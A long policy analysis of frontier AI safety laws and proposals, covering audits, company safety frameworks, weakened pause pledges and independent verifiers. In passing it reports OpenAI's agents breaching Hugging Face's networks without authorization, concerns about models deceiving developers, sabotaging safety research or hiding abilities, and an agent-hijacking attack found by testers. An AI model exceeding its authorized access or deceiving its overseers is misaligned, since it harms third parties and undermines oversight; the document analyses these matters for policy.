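Bos told Pritzker that presenting SB 315 as aligned with the California and New York laws was misleading. She was right about the audit, although the version of New York's RAISE Act introduced in March 2025 would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors and send a yearly report to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

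Accounts differ on when the audit requirement was removed. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, written after the legislature passed the bill, lists third-party audits among its requirements. MultiState reports that legislators had removed them in an earlier amendment. The bill's history on Open States, a website that tracks legislation, shows amendments on June 3 and June 9, 2025, and passage by the Senate on June 12.

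MultiState's account fits the other evidence better. In December, a person familiar with the talks told Axios what Governor Kathy Hochul's rewrite had removed, and the list in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) does not include an audit. The bill as passed did require developers to review their own safety protocols every year and to keep test records that third parties could use to repeat the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Someone could easily mistake those duties for an outside audit.

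The New York State Senate's amended text has no audit section. Legislators probably dropped the audit in early June 2025, six months before Hochul, according to City & State New York (2025), opened negotiations with a near copy of California's SB 53. The NYU center blames industry influence, and AI companies and start-ups did press for a bill closer to California's, but none of these accounts names a company that asked for the audit to be removed.

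Hochul's rewrite removed a limit on releases. The bill that legislators had passed would have barred developers from releasing a model if they found that it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a weak form of release control because it relied on the developer's own assessment. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

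Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill on May 15, 2026 to restore the audit requirement. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) already addressed much of what CCIA asked of Illinois three weeks later. Until 2029, a developer could hire any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029, it could use only verifiers accredited by the state, which would have until July 2028 to adopt rules on expertise, conflicts of interest, access and the contents of reports. A verifier's payment could not depend on its findings at any point.

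The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework, as in Illinois, and point out where the framework was too unclear to audit properly. This would give companies a reason to replace vague promises with specific ones. It would also examine the developer's redactions and look for public statements that conflicted with the findings.

The bill would exempt the full report from the state's freedom-of-information law to protect secrets. The attorney general could inspect it, and the verifier would publish a summary without trade secrets or security-sensitive details. The associations could still reasonably object to the timing. If the bill passed in its original form, the duty would begin at the end of January 2027, almost a year before the one in Illinois and well before the state had accredited any verifiers.

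### Smaller and open-weight developers

Critics of the large laboratories often support some form of regulation but do not trust the companies asking for it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would "strangle new companies in the cradle". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams. The states' revenue threshold protects newcomers for now, but a federal law might set a lower threshold or none at all.

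The American Conservative also distrusts the evaluators. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with that much to lose might well hesitate to publish a damaging finding. This is a good argument for strict independence rules, but not for doing without outside evaluators.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network told Illinois legislators that the definition of a frontier model could also cover small companies that build on open models trained with enough computing power. Those companies would then have only the lighter duties until their revenue passed the threshold. New York partly eased this concern. The original RAISE Act also applied to distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, but MultiState notes that the final version leaves them out.

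Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI for businesses, objects mainly to who would be in charge. Pielemeier and colleagues cite its post *Who gets to define the rules for AI* as an example of competitors pushing back against recent calls for regulation. In September its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be responsible for making AI safe (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He called the risks real and wanted the public and governments to find the answers in consultation with industry. He was also suspicious of Amodei's request to loosen antitrust law to let companies cooperate on safety. In its submission on the White House's AI plan, Cohere warned against one-size-fits-all rules and "unnecessary burdens". A public regulator that imposes duties in proportion to risk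 would fit these statements better than an industry-run body like the one Google proposes.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a handful of companies are coming to decide "who can work at the frontier" in the name of safety. His argument applies more directly to release controls, which could leave the strongest models with their developers and a few selected customers, than to compliance audits. An audit does not restrict who can use or study a model, and it lets outsiders check companies they now have to trust.

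Open-weight models have wide support in the industry. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Cohere, OpenAI and Google signed a letter in their favor, and that Anthropic was the one major company that did not. But these models are difficult to regulate after release. The law professor Ellen Goodman said in a panel discussion that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models," according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

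A compliance audit works in much the same way for an open-weight developer as for any other, because the auditor examines what the company did before it published the model. If someone discovers a danger after release, Anthropic's proposed agency could make a developer restrict access to a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. A review before release may therefore be the only one that can change the outcome for open-weight models. Zuckerberg replies that open models also help defenders, and he cites the use of widely available models to patch vulnerabilities in security incidents like the one at Hugging Face. His example shows that defenders benefit, but not that they gain more than attackers do.

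## Whether published safety frameworks bind the companies that write them

The Illinois audit, Google's process audit and the duty in all three states to follow a published framework are useful only if the framework contains promises worth enforcing, but the developer writes those promises and can change them. Suppose that in the invented example of the ten simulated networks, the company's own test had shown the model breaking into seven, above its limit of three. The company could raise the limit to eight, release the model, and still comply with the wording of the state laws, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

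How much it would add to have outsiders judge the danger as well depends on how far companies' own promises have restrained them.

### How publicity is supposed to restrain a company

People who favor publication expect it to affect a company's reputation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer with a weak framework may find it harder to hire researchers or keep regulators' trust. The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Publication also lets people compare developers. Once one developer has promised to hire outside auditors, its rivals can't easily call the idea impractical. SB 53 also penalizes misleading statements about compliance.

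Anthropic's early experience gives this theory some support. When it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first two and a half years. To meet its own rules, it had built filters that block content useful for making chemical and biological weapons, and it activated a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own policy, so its claim that the rules caused the better safeguards deserves some caution. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

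Publishing a safety promise does not bind a company if the wording is so loose that nothing could break it, or if the company withdraws the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Legal penalties may encourage vague wording, because a company that promises a particular test with a particular pass mark faces more legal risk than one that promises to test "as appropriate".

### What the graders measured

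Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies, including all six developers in this dispute, against 65 criteria. The criteria come from a model of risk management that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers split the scoring, rating each criterion from 0 to 100%, and two others checked the results. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

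These scores compare a young industry with older ones, so low scores were likely. A fairer benchmark is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies already had on each criterion, and no company comes close to that. However, some of the best provisions came from companies outside the leading five developers, and those companies may make bold promises more readily because they are less likely to have to keep them.

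Most of the twelve companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Ten scored at least 50% for explaining how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model, but all twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check.

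Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which was safety frameworks. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within an area. No company scored above a C+ overall. The reviewers found that the published frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. California's law was in force by then, but it does not require companies to promise a pause.

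Neither grading can establish whether companies do what they say. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House, most of them in 2023, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies' average score was 53.3%.

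This does not mean that the companies broke almost half their promises. A "no" meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and for most of the commitments the companies had never agreed to publish any. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, for example, where there are good reasons for some secrecy. (The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and the results section 22.9%. Only the lower figure is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.)

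Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but would probably have done so anyway to sell the models. The 53.3% is best read as the share of commitments that an outsider could confirm from the companies' own publications. The White House had created no way to check the rest.

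| Developer | Content of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 83.3% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | 73.3% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | 66.7% |
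| xAI | 16% | D | F | Did not sign |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the Index's table but a C+ in its text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every column, but the order below them depends on what the graders counted. Meta beats Google DeepMind by a point in the SaferAI study because Meta's framework describes specific threats and commits the company to more monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on optional wording. The Index puts Google DeepMind ahead, but the overall grades also reflect military contracts, lawsuits over suicides, whether the company answered the Institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. A legislator can therefore learn little from those grades about whether a framework is enforceable.

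The two sources are also less independent than they look. The Index took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although the Index's own reviewers gave the grades. One of those reviewers leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's study.

### Promises rewritten without explanation

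Two companies, including xAI, changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such specialists unredacted versions of its publications. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. It published no model card with the release, despite having committed to share evaluation results.

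Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise in 2025. One threshold had covered models that could speed up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the example and referred to "historical rates". The revised framework also allowed the company to justify a release by arguing that its model added little risk compared with competitors' models. If several developers adopt that argument, each can cite the others' models, and the standard can fall without any of them deciding to lower it. The Index's reviewers found similar conditions in other companies' frameworks, including OpenAI's.

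Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified its changes. They may have had good reasons, such as finding that a threshold measured the wrong thing, and either company may have kept stricter rules internally. Revising these documents is also normal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists periodic updating among the features these policies share. SB 53 has since improved matters by requiring companies to justify material changes publicly, but the justification doesn't have to convince anyone.

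### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, linked capability levels to safeguards and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The third version, released on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that commitment, a change Anthropic explained at length. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes what replaced it.

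The main argument for the change is that a pause by one company would not make the world safe. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, it would fall behind and could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that one company cannot implement some of the strictest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research institute RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

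The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could have provided better evidence, but they took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

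The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Existing safeguards stay in place. Anthropic had committed to protecting the weights of more capable models against theft by states, but this is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and promises a risk report every three to six months. The policy requires outside review of those reports only in narrow circumstances.

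People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got a different impression. Williams and Freund traced the pledge's exception through the earlier versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Before removing the pledge, Anthropic loosened it in the second version by extending the exception to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

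*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. One of the Index's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic would not honor. They valued the risk reports, particularly because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, but noted that the company would still be evaluating its own work.

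Their defense is persuasive as advice to Anthropic, but it should worry anyone relying on publication alone. Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had forced the company to stop anything. The company did not restore the pledge despite the damage to its reputation, and the Index still ranked it first in July. Comparing companies does little to punish one that breaks a promise when most of its competitors have promised less.

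Anthropic's reasoning supports legislation, because a law could bind all competitors at once. Williams and Freund wrote that the company was not pushing for rules strong enough to match its argument. Three months later, Anthropic proposed a law that would require outside review of every covered developer's risk reports, which is more than its own policy requires.

### Two frameworks in one company

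SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped the pledge, but the law allows such changes. In any case, the company had written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet its legal duties.

OpenAI followed with its governance framework on May 28, 2026, the day of the Illinois House vote. According to OpenAI (2026), its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document applies the relevant parts of the older one to specific legal duties.

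Having two documents is useful because regulators get a text arranged around the statute, and the company can experiment in the voluntary framework without creating a legal obligation each time. But if a company breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary framework, it can argue that it has not broken the law. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might still apply, for instance if the company claimed to be following the voluntary framework when it was not. A legislature could avoid the problem by treating every published safety commitment as part of the statutory framework, but companies would then have a reason to publish fewer commitments.

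### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

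OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in its tests, and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. But it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

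The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint was still only an allegation when she reported it on February 10.

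The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promise with its conduct because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report. But publication could not settle what the promise meant. If OpenAI's reading is correct, a central safeguard was worded so badly that informed readers misunderstood when it applied. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI departed from its framework within weeks of the law taking effect. In both cases, OpenAI itself decided what the promise meant as it released the model.

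A compliance auditor would have faced the same difficulty. She could have confirmed that OpenAI ran its tests and that the Safety Advisory Group saw the results, but she would have had to interpret the clause before saying whether the company had complied. Senator Gounardes's bill in New York would at least require her to report that the clause was unclear. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule for frameworks would make vague wording riskier for developers. SB 53 doesn't settle the matter, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law remains unclear on what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

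Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. Even that is hard to enforce if a developer can decide after the fact what its plan meant.

### The Hugging Face breach and the reporting deadlines

Incident reporting depends less on a company's own framework than any other part of these laws, because the statutes define what a developer must report and when. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a test of both requirements. The dates below for the attack and for OpenAI's discovery of it come from OpenAI's August technical report, and the two deadlines are counted from the date of discovery.

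| Date in 2026 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The attack takes place |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses it |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 23 | A 72-hour deadline, as in New York and Illinois, would expire |
| August 4 | California's 15-day deadline would expire |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The last date is the date of the full account, but the deadlines apply only to a first report to the state. OpenAI could have sent California that report much earlier. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect.

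Probably none of the three laws would have required a report. A break-in at another company's network does not by itself cause death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, so this one could have counted only as a model's deception of its developer. A regulator would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, that they did so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to METR's separate investigation, the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, so OpenAI could have contested at least the second point.

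Officials asked for information instead. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined a 15-state coalition seeking transparency and accountability from OpenAI. The coalition alleges that the company's model gained unauthorized access to several computer networks and operated without adequate safeguards. Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law like those California, New York and Illinois have passed.

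A 72-hour deadline would have helped Hugging Face no more than a 15-day one, because Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. OpenAI discovered their involvement a week after the attack ended, and either deadline would have started only at that point. If the law had covered the incident, other possible victims could have learned of the attack up to 12 days sooner under the shorter deadline. To shorten the week-long delay before discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, as OpenAI proposed in September.

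The public also can't tell whether OpenAI reported the breach to California, because the state keeps incident reports confidential.

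## What an independent audit can establish, and who should choose and pay the auditor

An outside auditor could check, without publishing the details, whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to California. Her findings would depend on the question she had to answer and on the records, people and systems the developer had to give her access to. Who hired her might affect whether she reported what she found.

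### The audit clauses compared

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a "large" developer to have a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by a new Commerce Department official, to judge whether its safety measures were good enough. A developer would count as large if, over the preceding three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

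In the June draft, one IVO would have done both jobs for every large developer, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Splitting the jobs makes sense while specialists are scarce, because more firms can check records than can judge how dangerous a model is. The clauses may change again, since Representative Trahan announced a rewrite in November.

| Design | Question | Access | Publication | Who appoints and pays |
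|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: SB 315 | Did the developer substantially comply with the Act's section on frameworks, reports and public statements? | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Did the developer substantially comply with its own framework? | Materials, records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result |
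| FRONTIER Act: IVO | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable? | Materials, records, staff and systems, on a continuing basis | Summary and redacted report within 30 days; the full report goes to the government | The developer retains a licensed IVO |
| Anthropic's proposal | Is the developer's risk report informative and well reasoned, and is it right about the level of risk? | The unredacted report, the most capable models, and answers to questions | The evaluator publishes a review | The developer at first; agencies might assign evaluators |
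| Google's proposal | Did the developer follow its own framework? | A predefined set of documents | None; the report goes to FARO | The developer |

The Illinois General Assembly required an audit of compliance with all of the Act's section 10, which governs transparency reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and misleading statements as well as the developer's own promises. The federal compliance audit copies much of the Illinois wording but checks only whether the company follows its own framework.

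The federal bill gives auditors stronger access rights, since it entitles them to access staff and systems, whereas the Illinois Act mentions only "materials". An Illinois auditor could read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, but might have no right to question the people who attended. Under either text, the developer could forbid auditors to copy or remove documents and require them to read the documents on its premises.

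The Illinois auditor must describe any material departure from the rules and the company's reasons for it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Latham & Watkins suggest companies prepare by arranging board oversight, written procedures for escalating incidents and a formal process for changing the framework. The assessment of internal controls may be more useful than the verdict on compliance, because it can expose a weakness before the company breaks a promise.

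The developer decides what to redact from the audit report. In Illinois, the state agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted version, even when they ask for the report. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

An IVO would have to send its full report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for a company to negotiate a finding away before officials saw it, a danger in Google's plan to let companies fix problems before the auditor finalizes the report. Officials could also challenge a redaction in the public version as too broad. The report would have to describe any important limits the developer had placed on the IVO's access.

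Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. A model expected to speed up drug research could therefore pass with weaker protection against biological misuse than a less useful model. An IVO would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened and weigh it against benefits that the developer has an incentive to exaggerate. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator considers only the risk, so it would not have to assess the benefits.

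Each IVO would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a license, and the Commerce official would have to find them adequate. Two licensed IVOs could still reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer would prefer the more lenient one.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a company's framework applies to "every model we release". The company tests those models exactly as promised and keeps good records. Its engineers also use a stronger, unreleased model to write code and run experiments. Nobody has tested this model against the framework's thresholds, because the framework does not cover it.

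The Illinois Act requires a framework to describe how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. If a company followed a framework that omitted this, the auditor would confirm that it had followed the framework but would also have to report a violation of the Act. The company could easily correct the omission by adding a sentence such as "we assess internal models as appropriate". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that nobody can meaningfully audit commitments that vague. It suggests that the state agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves, though the guidance would not be binding.

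Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would pass the compliance audit because it did everything in its framework. The bill separately requires a framework to cover each of the developer's frontier models, so the company would be breaking the law, but reporting that is not part of the auditor's task. It is part of the IVO's task, which the bill expressly extends to internal use, so the IVO could report the gap and recommend a correction. The company would have 14 days to say what it would do, and the IVO another seven to say whether that was enough. But a developer with $4 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI spending over three years would not need an IVO. The passing audit might then be the only outside opinion on its safety measures, unless officials noticed the omission themselves.

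Under Anthropic's proposal, the gap in the framework would matter less, because the risk report must also cover substantially riskier internal models. If the company left this model out, arguing that it was not substantially riskier, the evaluator could publish its disagreement.

Under Google's proposal, the company would pass the initial audit. The auditor would work from documents such as model cards, and a model that the company has never released may not have one, so the auditor might finish without learning that the model existed. The later, substantive audits that Google proposes could cover the model, but only if FARO adopted a standard for internal use.

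The designs that catch the omission work only if the auditor knows the model exists. A list supplied by the company cannot prove that it has no other models. An auditor could compare the list with records of the company's computing use, or ask engineers which models they work with. Both checks require more than access to a fixed set of documents.

### How sure an auditor can be

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many coauthors propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors spend a limited time on one system and rely heavily on information from the company. Higher levels give them more access, extend the audit to the whole company and reduce their dependence on what the company tells them. At the highest, AAL-4, verification is continuous and designed to work even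 if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

These levels measure the strength of the evidence, not the importance of the question. A quick AAL-1 review of the danger itself might be more informative than an AAL-4 audit of compliance, though a dishonest company could more easily mislead the AAL-1 reviewer.

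None of the legislative texts requires a particular assurance level. Since the auditing standards that Illinois refers to do not yet exist for frontier AI, the first auditors will largely decide how thoroughly to investigate. A company could truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent audit without saying how much the auditor had seen. Illinois does require the report to describe the method and the information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, unless the company redacted too much. The comparison would be easier if every auditor stated an assurance level.

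### What outside reviewers have done so far

Developers have already let outsiders examine their claims about risk, mostly by agreement. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low, though not negligible, chance that its Claude Opus 4 model would cause a catastrophe by working against its users or developer. METR read the unredacted report, agreed with the overall conclusion and published its disagreements with parts of the reasoning. Anthropic later proposed making a similar kind of review compulsory. But the model had already been on the market for five months, so METR's review could not have affected the decision to release it.

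METR had less freedom in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published that August. OpenAI showed METR the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about its training, which helped METR judge whether its tests were missing anything. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. Readers had to trust that OpenAI had not changed the findings, whether or not it had, which defeats part of the purpose of an outside review. Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act would both remove the developer's veto, although the Act would let the developer redact the public version.

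METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The Illinois ban on paying an auditor according to the result would not address this dependence, but a legal right to access would.

Government institutes have found faults that the developers then fixed. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two security weaknesses. Combined with a way of hijacking the AI, they let an attacker take over the computer about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, using versions with some safeguards removed and information OpenAI had not published. It submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

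These tests are good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find problems a developer has missed. They are weaker evidence of whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because the testers were looking for particular weaknesses to repair. OpenAI also provided much of the public account and could decide what to describe. The institutes had no legal right to test the models and no power to make OpenAI act on what they found.

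METR's 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face breach was different again because it followed an actual incident. Its reviewers examined what OpenAI's agents had done, so they did not have to guess which test would reveal the danger, but the investigation came too late to prevent the breach.

**Embedded evaluators.** In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators with daily access could see models before release and notice any used only internally. They could also follow decisions as staff made them, instead of reconstructing them from records a year later. The nearest legal equivalent is the IVO's "ongoing assessment" in the FRONTIER Act.

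Embedded evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions or rely on their goodwill. They need a guaranteed right to publish and protection from dismissal for unwelcome findings. The reported size of Anthropic's contract with Accenture doesn't show how much the evaluators can see or what happens when they disagree with the company. A promise made in September also has little track record by early December, and without a law, either company could withdraw it.

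### California's verification bodies and auditor register

California has started to regulate independent reviewers but does not yet require any developer to hire one. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and signed AB 1405 the same month.

SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027 and sets up what the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls a "voluntary flexible framework". The state's Government Operations Agency will require IVOs to have the right expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. It will also convene working groups to help identify safety standards. Identifying those standards is the harder task, and progress on it would help every other plan in this dispute, especially Google's.

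AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, no person or company may offer or conduct an AI audit in California without registering. The register should make it harder for a firm with no relevant experience to sell a certificate. But it could also deter small research groups if the state interpreted "AI audit" broadly and registration was expensive. METR's reviews of risk reports are useful partly because a specialist group can do them quickly, so the state should exclude bad auditors without driving out such groups.

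An early version of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for taking part by giving them civil immunity for harm caused by a model that one of these private bodies had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Developers would have had a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier, because its approval would have protected them from lawsuits even if the model was dangerous. McNerney's summary of the signed law does not include immunity.

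Without it, developers have less reason to volunteer. Some might still do so to reassure customers, or to have something to report under SB 53, which requires them to describe their use of third parties. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. IVOs could supply expertise that those bodies lack, but California cannot yet require a developer to give one access.

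The FRONTIER Act gives immunity to the verifier instead of the developer. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without immunity, few firms would agree to assess a frontier model, because one mistake could bankrupt them and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. But immunity also removes a reason for the IVO to be careful.

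The bill relies on licensing instead. The Commerce official would have to revoke the license of an independent verification organization (IVO) if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule is sensible for failures that officials can detect, but catastrophes are so rare that an IVO could approve weak safeguards for years before anything exposed its mistake.

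The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep AI auditors honest. It compares them with the large accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Enron's investors had already lost their money by the time Andersen collapsed. In 2002 Congress, unwilling to rely on reputation alone, banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. The Illinois Act forbids a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but does not specify whether a consulting contract counts as one.

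### The experiment in Gujarat

Better evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports a two-year field experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own private auditor, much as AI developers will in Illinois.

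The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made several changes together:

- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- other technicians returned to some factories to repeat the auditor's readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

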